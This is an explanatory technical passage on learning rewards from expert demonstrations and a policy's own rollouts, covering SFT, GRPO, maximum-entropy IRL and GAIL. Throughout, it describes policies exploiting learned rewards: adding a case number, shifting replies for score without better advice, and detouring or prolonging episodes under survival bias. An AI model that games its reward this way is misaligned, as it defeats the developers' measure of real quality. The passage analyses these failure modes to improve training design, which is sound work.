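# Learning a reward from expert demonstrations and a policy's own rollouts, and how policies exploit it

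## Why fitting a reward takes both demonstrations and rollouts

In imitation learning, a system learns a skill from examples of someone exercising it. A program might learn to drive from recordings of a human driver, or a language model might learn to answer questions from answers that specialists wrote. The simplest method trains the system to copy the examples. Inverse reinforcement learning first uses the examples to infer a scoring function, or reward, on which the expert's behaviour does well, and then trains the system to score well on it.

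In recent work with language models, researchers infer the reward from the expert's outputs and those of the model being trained, so no person has to rate anything. But the model then optimises a score learned by comparing the two sets of outputs, and it may find ways to raise the score that have little to do with what made the expert good.

### Policy, reward and the training step

Suppose a housing charity wants a language model to answer tenants' letters as its best adviser does, and has a file of past letters with the adviser's replies. Each letter is a prompt, x, and each reply is a response, y. The model is a policy, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses given a prompt. It generates a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the reply is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The adviser's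 replies are expert demonstrations, though the expert could also be a stronger model. A reply written by the policy is a rollout, and it is on-policy if the current version of the model wrote it. A reward r(x, y) assigns each reply a number, with higher numbers for better replies.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its rollouts earn more reward. With language models, researchers usually add a cost for straying from where the model began. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics, write the objective as

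maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own replies. In the second, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's replies. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the new one favours replies that the reference would hardly ever give. The weight β sets the price of this KL penalty. The problem has an exact solution:

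π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a sum over all possible replies that makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best policy is the reference, reweighted. With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by about 7; with β at 0.1, by about 22,000.

A language model has too many possible replies for anyone to compute Z(x), so training approaches the solution in small steps. Most of the language-model studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for these steps. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of replies and the reward scores them. A reply's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four replies to one tenant score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The update raises the probability of the tokens in replies with positive advantage,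 lowers it for the rest, and clips the change so that one batch cannot move the policy far. GRPO uses the group's mean as its baseline, whereas an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to estimate how well a reply should do.

### What supervised fine-tuning leaves undone

The charity could train the model without a reward. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model sees a letter and the start of the adviser's reply, and learns to give high probability to the token the adviser wrote next. Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) make the connection by treating the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

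During this training, the model always continues text the adviser wrote, but in use it continues its own. If it misstates the type of tenancy in its opening sentence, it must continue from text the adviser would never have produced, and nothing in its training covered how to recover. One slip therefore makes the next more likely. Suppose the chance of a first slip is one in a thousand at each of 100 steps, and every step after a slip may also go wrong. The expected number of bad steps is then up to about 5, compared with 0.1 if slips were independent. This compounding error grows with the square of the reply's length. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even one that can consult the expert as it learns.

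This worst case may not apply to language models. Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, can avoid the penalty for length. Their result assumes that the model class can represent the expert and that training minimises the loss exactly. If the model class cannot represent the expert, errors grow with length again, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). Neural networks also do not minimise the loss exactly, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how the remaining error affects the result. The evidence is clearer for continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of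 the task, even when the physical system is stable. Compounding error is therefore a strong reason to train on rollouts in control, but a weaker one in text.

SFT has another gap, which does not depend on length. It gives the charity a model but no way to tell which of the model's replies are good. The probability the model assigns to a reply does not fill this gap, because it measures how typical the reply is of the model, and the model's bad habits are typical of it too.

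With a separate reward, the charity could use best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N replies to a letter and the charity sends the one with the highest score. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tried this with a small reward built on eight features of a response, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. They fitted one such reward for adult readers and one for children. The rewards scored a random demonstration above a random rollout 83% and 91% of the time. But a judge model preferred the highest-scoring of 16 candidates to another picked at random in only 58% of the comparisons that were not ties. Telling the expert from the model is apparently easier than telling one of the model's replies from another, and the 16 candidates were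 also fairly similar.

After SFT on 4,000 demonstrations, a model with three billion parameters won 79% of untied comparisons against the original model. Reinforcement learning on the fitted reward, using the same prompts, raised this to 86% when run after SFT, but reached only 72% without it. In this experiment, at least, the demonstrations contained information that SFT had not captured, but training on the reward was no substitute for SFT.

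### Why demonstrations alone do not determine a reward

Many rewards fit the adviser's file equally well. The simplest gives every reply the same score, which makes any way of answering optimal, including the adviser's, so no demonstration can rule it out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use this case to show that inferring a reward from demonstrations is ill-posed, a point they credit to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. A constant reward is also useless for training. In the exact solution above, it cancels against Z(x) and the policy stays at the reference. In GRPO, every reply's score equals its group's mean, so every advantage is zero.

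Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding a number to the reward that depends only on the letter changes neither the exact solution nor the GRPO advantages, since both depend only on reward differences between replies to the same letter. Cao and colleagues prove that tasks with many steps leave more ambiguity, with one free number for every state, even when the expert's policy is known perfectly. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward in a different environment.

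The harmful ambiguity concerns replies the adviser never wrote. The file contains only good replies, so a reward fitted only to score them highly can do so by scoring every reply highly, including rude, wrong and blank ones. In principle, we could require the adviser's replies to be probable relative to all possible replies, but that again requires Z(x). Zeng and colleagues describe offline methods that partly avoid this problem by extracting a reward from a fixed set of demonstrations token by token. The alternatives at each step are then the tokens in the model's vocabulary, which a program can list. Scoring whole replies still requires something to stand in for the alternatives.

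The policy's own rollouts provide the contrast needed to fit a reward to demonstrations, because they show where the policy now differs from the adviser. A reward fitted against scrambled text would only learn to tell replies from gibberish, which wouldn't help a policy that already writes coherent replies. Rollouts are also easy to generate for a language model, because its next state is just the existing text plus one token, whereas a robot has to act in the world or a simulator to find out what follows from an action. This is why Sun and van der Schaar treat a fixed set of demonstrations as enough to start with. However, the fitting treats every rollout as worse than the adviser's reply, even when it is just as good, so the method is reasonable only to the extent that the adviser is better than the policy.

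The idea is much older than its use with chatbots. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) chose, from the many rewards that fit an observed policy, the one that best separates that policy from worse ones. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) used the learner's own successive policies as the worse ones. Later work in control modeled the expert probabilistically (maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, 2008) and replaced the reward with a classifier (generative adversarial imitation learning, 2016). Between 2018 and 2021, several groups adapted these methods to recurrent networks and small pretrained language models. Sun and van der Schaar proposed them in 2024 as an alternative to human preference data for aligning larger models. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov's *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) used them to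 train models that reason before they answer, without a program to check the results during training.

Later algorithms keep the structure of Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm. It takes the reward to be a weighted sum of features, which for driving included the lane and the distance to the nearest car. Each round looks for the weights on which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. Finding the weights is in effect a classification problem, with the expert labelled +1 and the policies −1. The rounds stop when no weights give the expert a margin above some small ε. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, some mixture of the policies then performs within ε of the expert on that reward, even if the algorithm never found the true weights. In a simulator, two minutes of demonstration were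 enough to reproduce each of five driving styles. The method recovers the expert's behavior whether it is good or bad. When the expert hit as many cars as possible, the learned weight on collisions was positive.

### The loop, and where exploitation enters

For the charity, the procedure in Cai and colleagues comes to five steps.

1. Sample: draw a batch of letters from the file and have the current policy write replies.
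2. Compare: set these rollouts beside the adviser's replies to the same letters.
3. Fit: adjust the reward so that the adviser's replies score higher and the rollouts lower.
4. Train: run reinforcement learning with a KL penalty (here, GRPO) on the adjusted reward.
5. Repeat, with fresh rollouts from the changed policy.

A developer can either fit the reward once and then only train the policy on it (a frozen reward) or keep going back to fit the reward again (a refitted reward).

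The policy can exploit the reward during training, the fourth step, because the third step fits the reward to whatever separates the demonstrations from the rollouts. Suppose the adviser ends every reply with a case number and the early rollouts don't have one. The case number separates the two sets perfectly, so the reward comes to depend on it, and training produces a policy that adds a case number to every reply. The learned reward rises, but the advice is no better. Sun and van der Schaar warned of this for demonstrations that come from a different and stronger model, whose phrasing and formatting may be easier to detect than its quality. The policy can also exploit the reward because it was fitted only to replies like those from the first step. Training searches for the highest-scoring replies and can reach some unlike any demonstration or rollout, for which the score is only an extrapolation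 from the data.

The fifth step, refitting the reward, partly fixes this. Once every rollout includes a case number, the case number no longer distinguishes rollouts from demonstrations, so the next fit has to find some other difference. A reward fitted only to the initial policy is never corrected this way, and Wiliński and colleagues point out that it can keep rewarding cues that no longer distinguish anything. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) suggest that repeatedly refitting a capable enough reward model will exhaust the superficial differences and push the model towards the ones that matter. On three tasks with exact answers, including four-digit multiplication, their policies matched or came close to policies trained on a direct check of correctness. However, a product of two numbers leaves much less room for differences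 in style than a letter of advice does, so these results may not carry over to writing such letters.

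## Deriving the reward update: raise the expert's score, lower the policy's

In the third step of the loop, the charity adjusts the reward so that the adviser's replies score higher and the rollouts score lower. To decide how far to move each score, it can count a reward as good if the best policy under that reward would probably have written the replies in the adviser's file.

### From the likelihood to two averages

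Let r_φ be a reward with adjustable parameters φ, such as the weights of a neural network, and let π*_φ be the best policy for it under the KL penalty. The charity looks for the φ that gives the adviser's replies the highest average log-probability under that policy:

L(φ) = E_expert[ log π*_φ(y | x) ]

The logarithm of the exact solution for the best policy has three parts:

log π*_φ(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r_φ(x, y)/β − log Z_φ(x)

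The first part does not depend on φ. The gradient of the second, which is the direction in which to change φ to raise it fastest, is ∇r_φ(x, y)/β. The third contains Z, known as the partition function, which also depends on φ:

Z_φ(x) = Σ_y′ π_ref(y′ | x) · exp( r_φ(x, y′)/β )

The gradient of log Z is the gradient of Z divided by Z:

∇ log Z_φ(x) = Σ_y′ [ π_ref(y′ | x) · exp( r_φ(x, y′)/β ) / Z_φ(x) ] · ∇r_φ(x, y′)/β

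The expression in square brackets is π*_φ(y′ | x) again, so the sum is an average over replies that the best policy would write. Putting the parts together gives

∇L(φ) = (1/β) · ( E_expert[ ∇r_φ(x, y) ] − E_π*[ ∇r_φ(x, y′) ] )

This is the expert-minus-policy gradient, which Cai and colleagues also start from. It raises the scores of the adviser's replies and lowers the scores of the policy's. The lowering comes entirely from Z, and it rules out the trivial solution of scoring everything highly, because raising every reply's score equally adds the same amount to both averages and cancels.

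The update requires only an average over the best policy's replies, which a handful of rollouts per letter can estimate. This avoids computing Z, which with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would mean summing over about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens. The estimated average is noisy but has no systematic error, as long as the rollouts come from the best policy for the current reward.

Roboticists derive the same update from a different starting point and call the method maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as a search for a distribution over trajectories (sequences of states and actions) whose average features match the expert's. Many distributions match, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which spreads its probability most evenly. That distribution has the form exp(w·f(τ))/Z, where f(τ) lists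 the features of trajectory τ and w their weights. It is the exact solution above with a uniform reference and β = 1. Since the gradient of w·f with respect to w is f, the update is the expert's average features minus the policy's. If 60% of the adviser's replies cite a statute and 20% of the rollouts do, the weight on citing a statute rises by 0.4 times the step size. The updates stop when the averages match, which was also the goal of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

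In small control problems, a program can compute Z exactly. Listing every path takes time that grows exponentially with path length, but *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a recursion that avoids this by combining paths that pass through the same state. The recursion doesn't help with text, because the state is everything written so far and different openings never lead to the same state.

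### An example with three replies

Suppose there is one letter with three possible replies, A, B and C. The adviser sends them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The reward has one number per reply, all zero at first, and the policy is also the reference. Each number affects only its own reply's score, so its average gradient over the adviser's or the policy's replies is the probability of that reply. With β and the step size set to 1, as in the table below, each number changes by the adviser's probability minus the policy's.

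| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Policy at the start | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| First update to the reward | +0.50 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Best policy for the new reward | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Second update | +0.35 | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| Reward when the updates stop | 1.51 | −0.15 | −1.36 |

The updates shrink as the policy approaches the adviser and stop when the two agree. The reward for each reply is then, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of the adviser's probability to the reference's (a log density ratio).

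B loses score even though the adviser sends it one time in five, because the policy sends it even more often. B may be as good a reply as A, and the adviser may prefer A out of habit. A's reward still ends up well above B's, because the reward measures how much more often the adviser writes a reply than the reference does. In that case, a policy trained harder on this reward, with a smaller β, would move from B to A and gain score without giving better advice.

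### Guided cost learning

A robot's designers have a harder time than the charity, because every rollout means moving a real arm. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, made maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning practical for this case. They wrote it in terms of a cost c, which is the reward with its sign reversed, and estimated Z from whatever trajectories the robot had already produced:

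loss = average c over the demonstrations + log( (1/M) Σ_j exp(−c(τ_j)) / q(τ_j) )

Here q(τ_j) is the probability that the robot's controllers produced sample τ_j. Dividing by it gives each sample an importance weight, so a low-cost trajectory that the controllers rarely produce counts for more. In the three-reply example, the old rollouts no longer come from the best policy after the first update, but the same correction applies. Weights of 1.65 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.67 for C change their frequencies to the best policy's 0.35, 0.29 and 0.36.

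The weights help only if q already covers the low-cost trajectories. Earlier methods drew samples from a fixed distribution. Guided cost learning instead updates the distribution as it learns the cost. In each iteration, it runs the current controller on the robot, adds the new trajectories to the pool, refits the cost, and takes a limited step to move the controller towards lower cost. As the cost changes, sampling therefore shifts towards the trajectories that contribute most to Z.

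The algorithm also adds the demonstrations to the samples that estimate Z. Without them, a small batch may contain no sample resembling a demonstration. The fit can then lower the demonstrations' cost indefinitely, because the first term of the loss falls and the estimate of Z does not change. Finn and her coauthors report that the loss often diverged this way in practice. With the demonstrations in both terms, lowering their cost also raises the estimate of Z, which stops the loss from falling indefinitely. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes the remedy as sampling half from the expert and half from the policy. This keeps the variance down when the policy misses low-cost trajectories. Nobody knows how likely a human is to produce a given demonstration, so the weights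 need a rough estimate of that probability, such as a Gaussian fitted to the demonstrations. The same paper proves that the procedure is equivalent to training a discriminator of a particular form.

With 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, a PR2 robot learned to place a plate in a dish rack in 100% of trials and to pour almonds into a cup with 84.7% success. An earlier method with a fixed sampling distribution had success rates of 0% and 10%. But when a new controller was trained from scratch on the cost function learned for pouring, success fell to 34%. The cost function was accurate near the trajectories it had been trained on, and the original controller, trained alongside it, had stayed near them. Reusing the cost function learned for the dish task did not reduce success.

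### When the policy lags behind the reward

The derivation requires rollouts from the best policy for the current reward. Training that policy to completion before every reward update would be too slow, so in practice the rollouts come from the current policy, which is only partly optimised for that reward. Cai and colleagues make this substitution explicitly in their derivation. The substitution biases the gradient, because the rollouts still show faults that the best policy would no longer have, and the update keeps penalising them.

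In the three-reply example, if the charity keeps the original rollouts and never updates the policy, every update stays at +0.5, −0.1 and −0.4. After three updates, the best policy for the reward happens to be close to the adviser, at 0.71, 0.18 and 0.12. After ten, it would send A 99.6% of the time. Unlike the likelihood, the difference between two fixed averages has no maximum, so a developer who uses this update with a fixed set of rollouts needs another way to stop it, such as a limit on the reward's size or the number of steps. Importance weights would correct the bias in principle, but when β is small they vary so widely that a single rollout can determine the estimate.

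A policy that lags only slightly behind the reward does less harm. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) alternates one policy improvement with one reward step and proves that this still converges to a stationary point, where the gradient of the likelihood is zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, that point is the maximum-entropy solution. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the guarantees to neural-network rewards, but only for sufficiently wide networks.

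### Likelihood-based rewards for language models

SFT also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. If the reward is flexible enough to produce any policy, SFT and reward learning have the same optimum, and any advantage of learning a reward must come from limits on the reward or from how training proceeds.

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example in which the reference policy gives three replies equal probability and the only demonstration is the third. SFT moves all the probability to the third reply. The reward-based policy keeps some on the others, but only because the example limits the reward to between 0 and R. With R at 1 and β at 0.5, the third reply gets a probability of 0.79 and the others get 0.11 each. As R grows without limit, the difference from SFT disappears.

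Li and colleagues proposed two algorithms. The first fits a separate reward model with the expert-minus-policy gradient and then trains the policy on it. The second needs no separate reward model because it rearranges the exact solution so that β·log(π/π_ref) serves as the reward. Its update raises the log-probability of the expert's reply and lowers that of the model's own rollout. But the average of ∇log π over fresh replies from the policy is always zero, because probabilities sum to one. With fresh rollouts, the lowering term therefore adds only noise, and the expected update is that of SFT. Any gain over SFT must come from outdated rollouts or from the logistic function that Li and colleagues apply to the difference to stop it growing without limit.

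The measured gains were modest. The second algorithm raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03 after generating rollouts ten times. Self-play fine-tuning, an earlier method that Li and colleagues show is a special case of this algorithm, reached 61.02 after generating them twice. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the best score was 37.69, compared with 37.27 for SFT.

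In their experiments with a separate reward model, Li and colleagues fitted the reward once, on rollouts from the starting model, and then trained the policy. Their convergence bound has the form 1/√(TK) + 1/T, where T is the number of times the policy produces new rollouts and K is the number of reward steps in between. Fitting the reward once means T = 1, so the second term doesn't shrink and the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. The trained policy still scored higher than SFT on an independent reward model with 7 billion parameters, but they had also used that model to select the 10,000 demonstrations. A companion paper, *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024), fits the reward to both demonstrations and human preference pairs, and reports better results than existing methods on language and robotics tasks.

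Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to train without rollouts. They give the model a value v(s), an estimate of the future reward from the text so far, s. Changes in value along a text add up to the value at its start, whoever wrote it, so the average over the policy's rollouts can become an average over the expert's text. For each expert token a, which extends s to s′, the loss is

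−log π(a | s) + λ · ( v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ·v(s′) )²

The first term is the SFT objective, and it is the only term left when λ is zero. The expression in brackets is the reward that the model implicitly assigns to the token, divided by λ, and γ discounts later rewards. The penalty keeps these rewards small and ties each token's probability to what follows it. On summarisation, translation and school mathematics, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, training with this penalty gave slightly better results than SFT and more varied outputs. Adding rollouts increased the variety but barely improved task performance.

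Rollouts mattered more for the reward itself. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the learned reward tracked output quality on every task only when the training data included some rollouts. With a tenth of the data on-policy, the rank correlation between reward and quality was 0.64 on one summarisation measure and 0.43 on translation, against about zero for rewards extracted from SFT models. It was only 0.17 on the mathematics problems, which Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest is because correctness depends only on the final number, while the reward adds up over the whole solution. A policy trained hard on such a reward could raise its score a lot without getting more answers right.

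Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, apply Li and colleagues' formulation to safety. They fit a separate reward for each of seven categories of harmful request, so that common hazards do not crowd out rare ones. The demonstrations are refusals that the language model wrote from prompt templates, so the expert is the same model with better instructions. As in Li and colleagues' experiments with a separate reward model, they finish fitting the rewards before they train the policy, which they do with GRPO. During policy training, they multiply each advantage by a coefficient that depends on how much the policy's reply differs from the demonstrated refusal and on the gap between their rewards. They report safer models than all their baselines, with no loss of usefulness. The coefficient cannot correct a reward that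 scores the wrong thing, because it only changes how strongly the policy responds to that reward.

### When many answers are correct

A tenant's question has many good answers, and the charity needs only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that maximising likelihood can fail in this situation even if every demonstration is correct.

In an example of the kind covered by one of their theorems, the charity knows that one of two lists contains exactly the acceptable replies to a letter. The true list has 101 replies and the false one has 100. They share a single reply, which the adviser always sends. A policy that picks evenly from a list gives that reply a probability of 1/100 if the list is the false one and 1/101 if it is the true one. The false list therefore has the higher likelihood however many demonstrations the adviser adds, and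 the resulting policy is right 1% of the time.

The reward update in this section has the same weakness. If each list defines a reward of 1 for its members and 0 for everything else, and the reference is uniform, the false list gives the adviser's reply the higher likelihood at every value of β. A completely flexible reward would avoid this by favouring the one reply the adviser sends, but that is memorisation and offers no guidance on a new letter. In another theorem, Joshi and colleagues let the policy distribute its probability among the correct answers in any way. The policy can then match the demonstrations perfectly on letters it has seen and still fail on nearly all new ones.

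These results assume that the true reward belongs to a known, limited set of candidates, while the adviser may choose among correct answers in any way. If instead the adviser's policy belongs to a limited set of candidates, maximizing likelihood works well, and for a perfect adviser its error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of demonstrations. The failures are also worst cases, and a pretrained model, unlike a uniform policy, favors some replies over others. Joshi and colleagues give a different learner that does not fit the adviser's distribution, and its error for a perfect adviser is proportional to log|R|/m, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. For a neural network, log|R| grows with the number of parameters, so taken literally, the bound would require more demonstrations than the reward model has parameters.

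The problem is harder when the adviser makes mistakes. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) considers a case with two possible replies, only one of them right, where the adviser picks the right one slightly more than half the time. A learner that sends one reply must work out which one the adviser favours, and it needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations to come within ε of the adviser's performance. A learner that may send both replies needs no demonstrations in this case, and in general needs on the order of 1/ε. When ε is 0.01, 1/ε is a hundred times smaller than 1/ε², so the learner needs roughly a hundredth as many demonstrations, but the charity would benefit only if someone could then tell which of the two replies was right.

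## Fitting the reward with a classifier that separates expert from policy

If the charity applies the expert-minus-policy update to a fixed set of rollouts, the scores keep drifting apart. Training a classifier instead lets them settle. The charity mixes the adviser's replies with the policy's and trains a second model, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D(x, y) that a reply came from the adviser. It then computes a reward from D that is higher for replies that resemble the adviser's. As the policy changes, the charity retrains the discriminator on new rollouts.

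*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced this method, usually shortened to GAIL, for simulated robots. GAIL adapts generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a classifier that separates its images from real ones.

### What the best discriminator computes

The discriminator maximises

E_expert[ log D(x, y) ] + E_policy[ log(1 − D(x, y)) ]

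which is the standard cross-entropy objective for two classes. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their D is 1 − D here.) Suppose the adviser writes some reply with probability p and the policy writes it with probability q. That reply contributes p·log D + q·log(1 − D) to the objective. The slope with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

D* = p / (p + q), and therefore log( D*/(1 − D*) ) = log( p/q )

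log(D/(1 − D)) is the logit, the number a classifier's network outputs before converting it to a probability. A perfectly trained discriminator's logit is therefore the log density ratio between the expert and the current policy.

In the three-reply example, the best discriminator for the starting policy gives D = 0.78 for A (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2)), 0.40 for B and 0.17 for C. The logits are 1.25, −0.41 and −1.61. Each is about 0.25 below the reward at which the earlier updates stopped, but adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the policy. In principle, fitting the discriminator once and then running one full round of reinforcement learning with β = 1 would make the policy match the adviser. But the discriminator estimates the ratio of adviser to policy probabilities poorly for replies that are rare in the data, so GAIL alternates small discriminator updates with small policy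 updates.

Substituting D* into the objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between expert and policy, minus 2·log 2. Ho and Ermon define this divergence as KL(policy ‖ m) + KL(expert ‖ m), where m is an even mixture of the two distributions. The policy's steps reduce the divergence, which reaches zero when the two distributions match and D is 0.5 everywhere.

For a robot, the discriminator scores pairs of states and actions, so GAIL matches how often the expert visits each state as well as what it does there. A policy that drifts into unfamiliar states earns little reward, so training encourages it to return, which behaviour cloning does not do. On simulated walking tasks, Ho and Ermon's policies nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. They matched the expert on the hardest task, a humanoid, where cloning never passed 60%. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018),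 in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, note that GAIL could learn from 200 expert steps but needed up to 25 million steps of the policy's own interaction with the environment. They cut this about tenfold by reusing old rollouts, without the importance weights that would correct for their having come from earlier policies.

### Turning D into a reward

The policy's objective in the game corresponds to the reward −log(1 − D), but researchers have used several other functions of D as the reward. In the table, ℓ is the logit.

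| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Bounded? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Above only | KL(m ‖ expert) |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Below only | Jensen–Shannon |
| ℓ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | No | KL(policy ‖ expert) |
| D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Yes | Vincze–Le Cam |
| −ℓ·exp(ℓ) | 0.24 | 0 | −19.78 | Above only | KL(expert ‖ policy) |

The choice of divergence matters most when the policy cannot match the expert exactly. Suppose an expert driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. KL(expert ‖ policy), which cloning minimises, heavily penalises a policy that neglects either side, so a policy too simple to represent both may average them and hit the obstacle. KL(policy ‖ expert) penalises actions the expert never takes, so a policy that always chooses one side is acceptable. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence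 Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) recommends KL(policy ‖ expert) for this reason, and reports that GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence can also lead a policy to average the two sides. However, a policy trained with KL(policy ‖ expert) may drop good ways of acting that the expert uses.

The names in the last column come from two different calculations. One finds which divergence a policy step reduces when D is held fixed. By this calculation, −log(1 − D) reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the logit reduces KL(policy ‖ expert). Since log D is the logit plus log(1 − D), it reduces the difference between those two divergences, which simplifies to twice KL(m ‖ expert). The other calculation substitutes D* into the average reward. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models with D itself as the reward, uses this method to obtain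 the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, a weighted squared difference between the distributions. But D* changes with the policy, so a step with D held fixed does not follow the gradient of that average. It reduces KL(expert ‖ m), one of the two terms in the Jensen–Shannon divergence. All these quantities are zero only when the policy matches the expert perfectly, so the distinction affects the path of training more than its ideal endpoint.

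With GRPO, the choice of function also affects which replies become more likely. If three replies to one letter have D values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, both D and the logit give advantages of −1.2, 0 and 1.2. With −log(1 − D), the advantages are −1.0, −0.4 and 1.4, and with log D they are −1.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The reply with a D value of 0.5 therefore becomes less likely under −log(1 − D) and more likely under log D.

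The reward −ℓ·exp(ℓ), from *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), is meant to make the policy spread out to cover everything the expert does. It peaks when D is about 0.27 and penalises the actions most typical of the expert. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks while varying over 50 design choices. This reward performed far worse than the alternatives, and they suspect that its exponential term produces extreme values.

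Among the other rewards, the logit did best when the expert was a trained policy, and −log(1 − D) did best when the expert was human. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a bounded divergence works better when the robot cannot reproduce the human's behaviour exactly. They had human demonstrations for only two tasks, though, so this is weak evidence for preferring −log(1 − D) with a human adviser. Damani and colleagues had another reason to avoid the logit, which can be negative. They multiply the reward by a pass-or-fail check of correctness, so a negative reward would penalise correct answers.

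### Survival bias

A robot's episode can end early, for instance when the robot falls over, and most implementations assign zero reward to everything afterwards. If every step's reward is negative, as with log D, the policy can increase its total reward by ending the episode early. If every step's reward is positive, as with −log(1 − D) or D, the policy gains reward by prolonging the episode. Either incentive can outweigh the incentive to imitate the expert.

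Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Suppose the policy goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator gives the move from 1 to 2 a D of 1/2, the move to the goal 2/3, and the move back 0. Under −log(1 − D), with natural logarithms, these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The policy gets more reward by adding a move that the discriminator correctly identifies as one the expert never makes.

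The bias can also make a reward appear to work even when it is unrelated to the demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must stay upright, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so every step earned a reward of 0.69 whatever the robot did. Without any demonstrations, the policy still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behaviour cloning.

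The logit can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the policy learns to end the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by continuing each finished episode in an artificial absorbing state, marked by a flag, which the discriminator scores like any other state. If the expert usually finishes quickly, the policy then earns a good reward for being in that state. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block, −log(1 − D) failed completely with 600 human demonstrations until they added the absorbing state. Orsini and colleagues confirmed the effect in a large study, where −log(1 − D) had a large advantage on tasks in which better behaviour meant longer episodes, but lost it once they added the absorbing state.

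A language-model discriminator mostly avoids this problem if it scores each finished reply once, because GRPO subtracts any constant shared by all the replies' scores. The problem would return if the discriminator scored every token and the reward were the sum, because longer replies would have more scores to add.

### Searching for a reward function automatically

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a better function instead of deriving one from a divergence. They started with log D, −log(1 − D), ℓ and −ℓ·exp(ℓ), and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine pairs of functions into new ones, written as code. For each candidate they trained a policy on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's. The best candidates became parents for the next round.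 After about 200 candidates and three hours, the winner was

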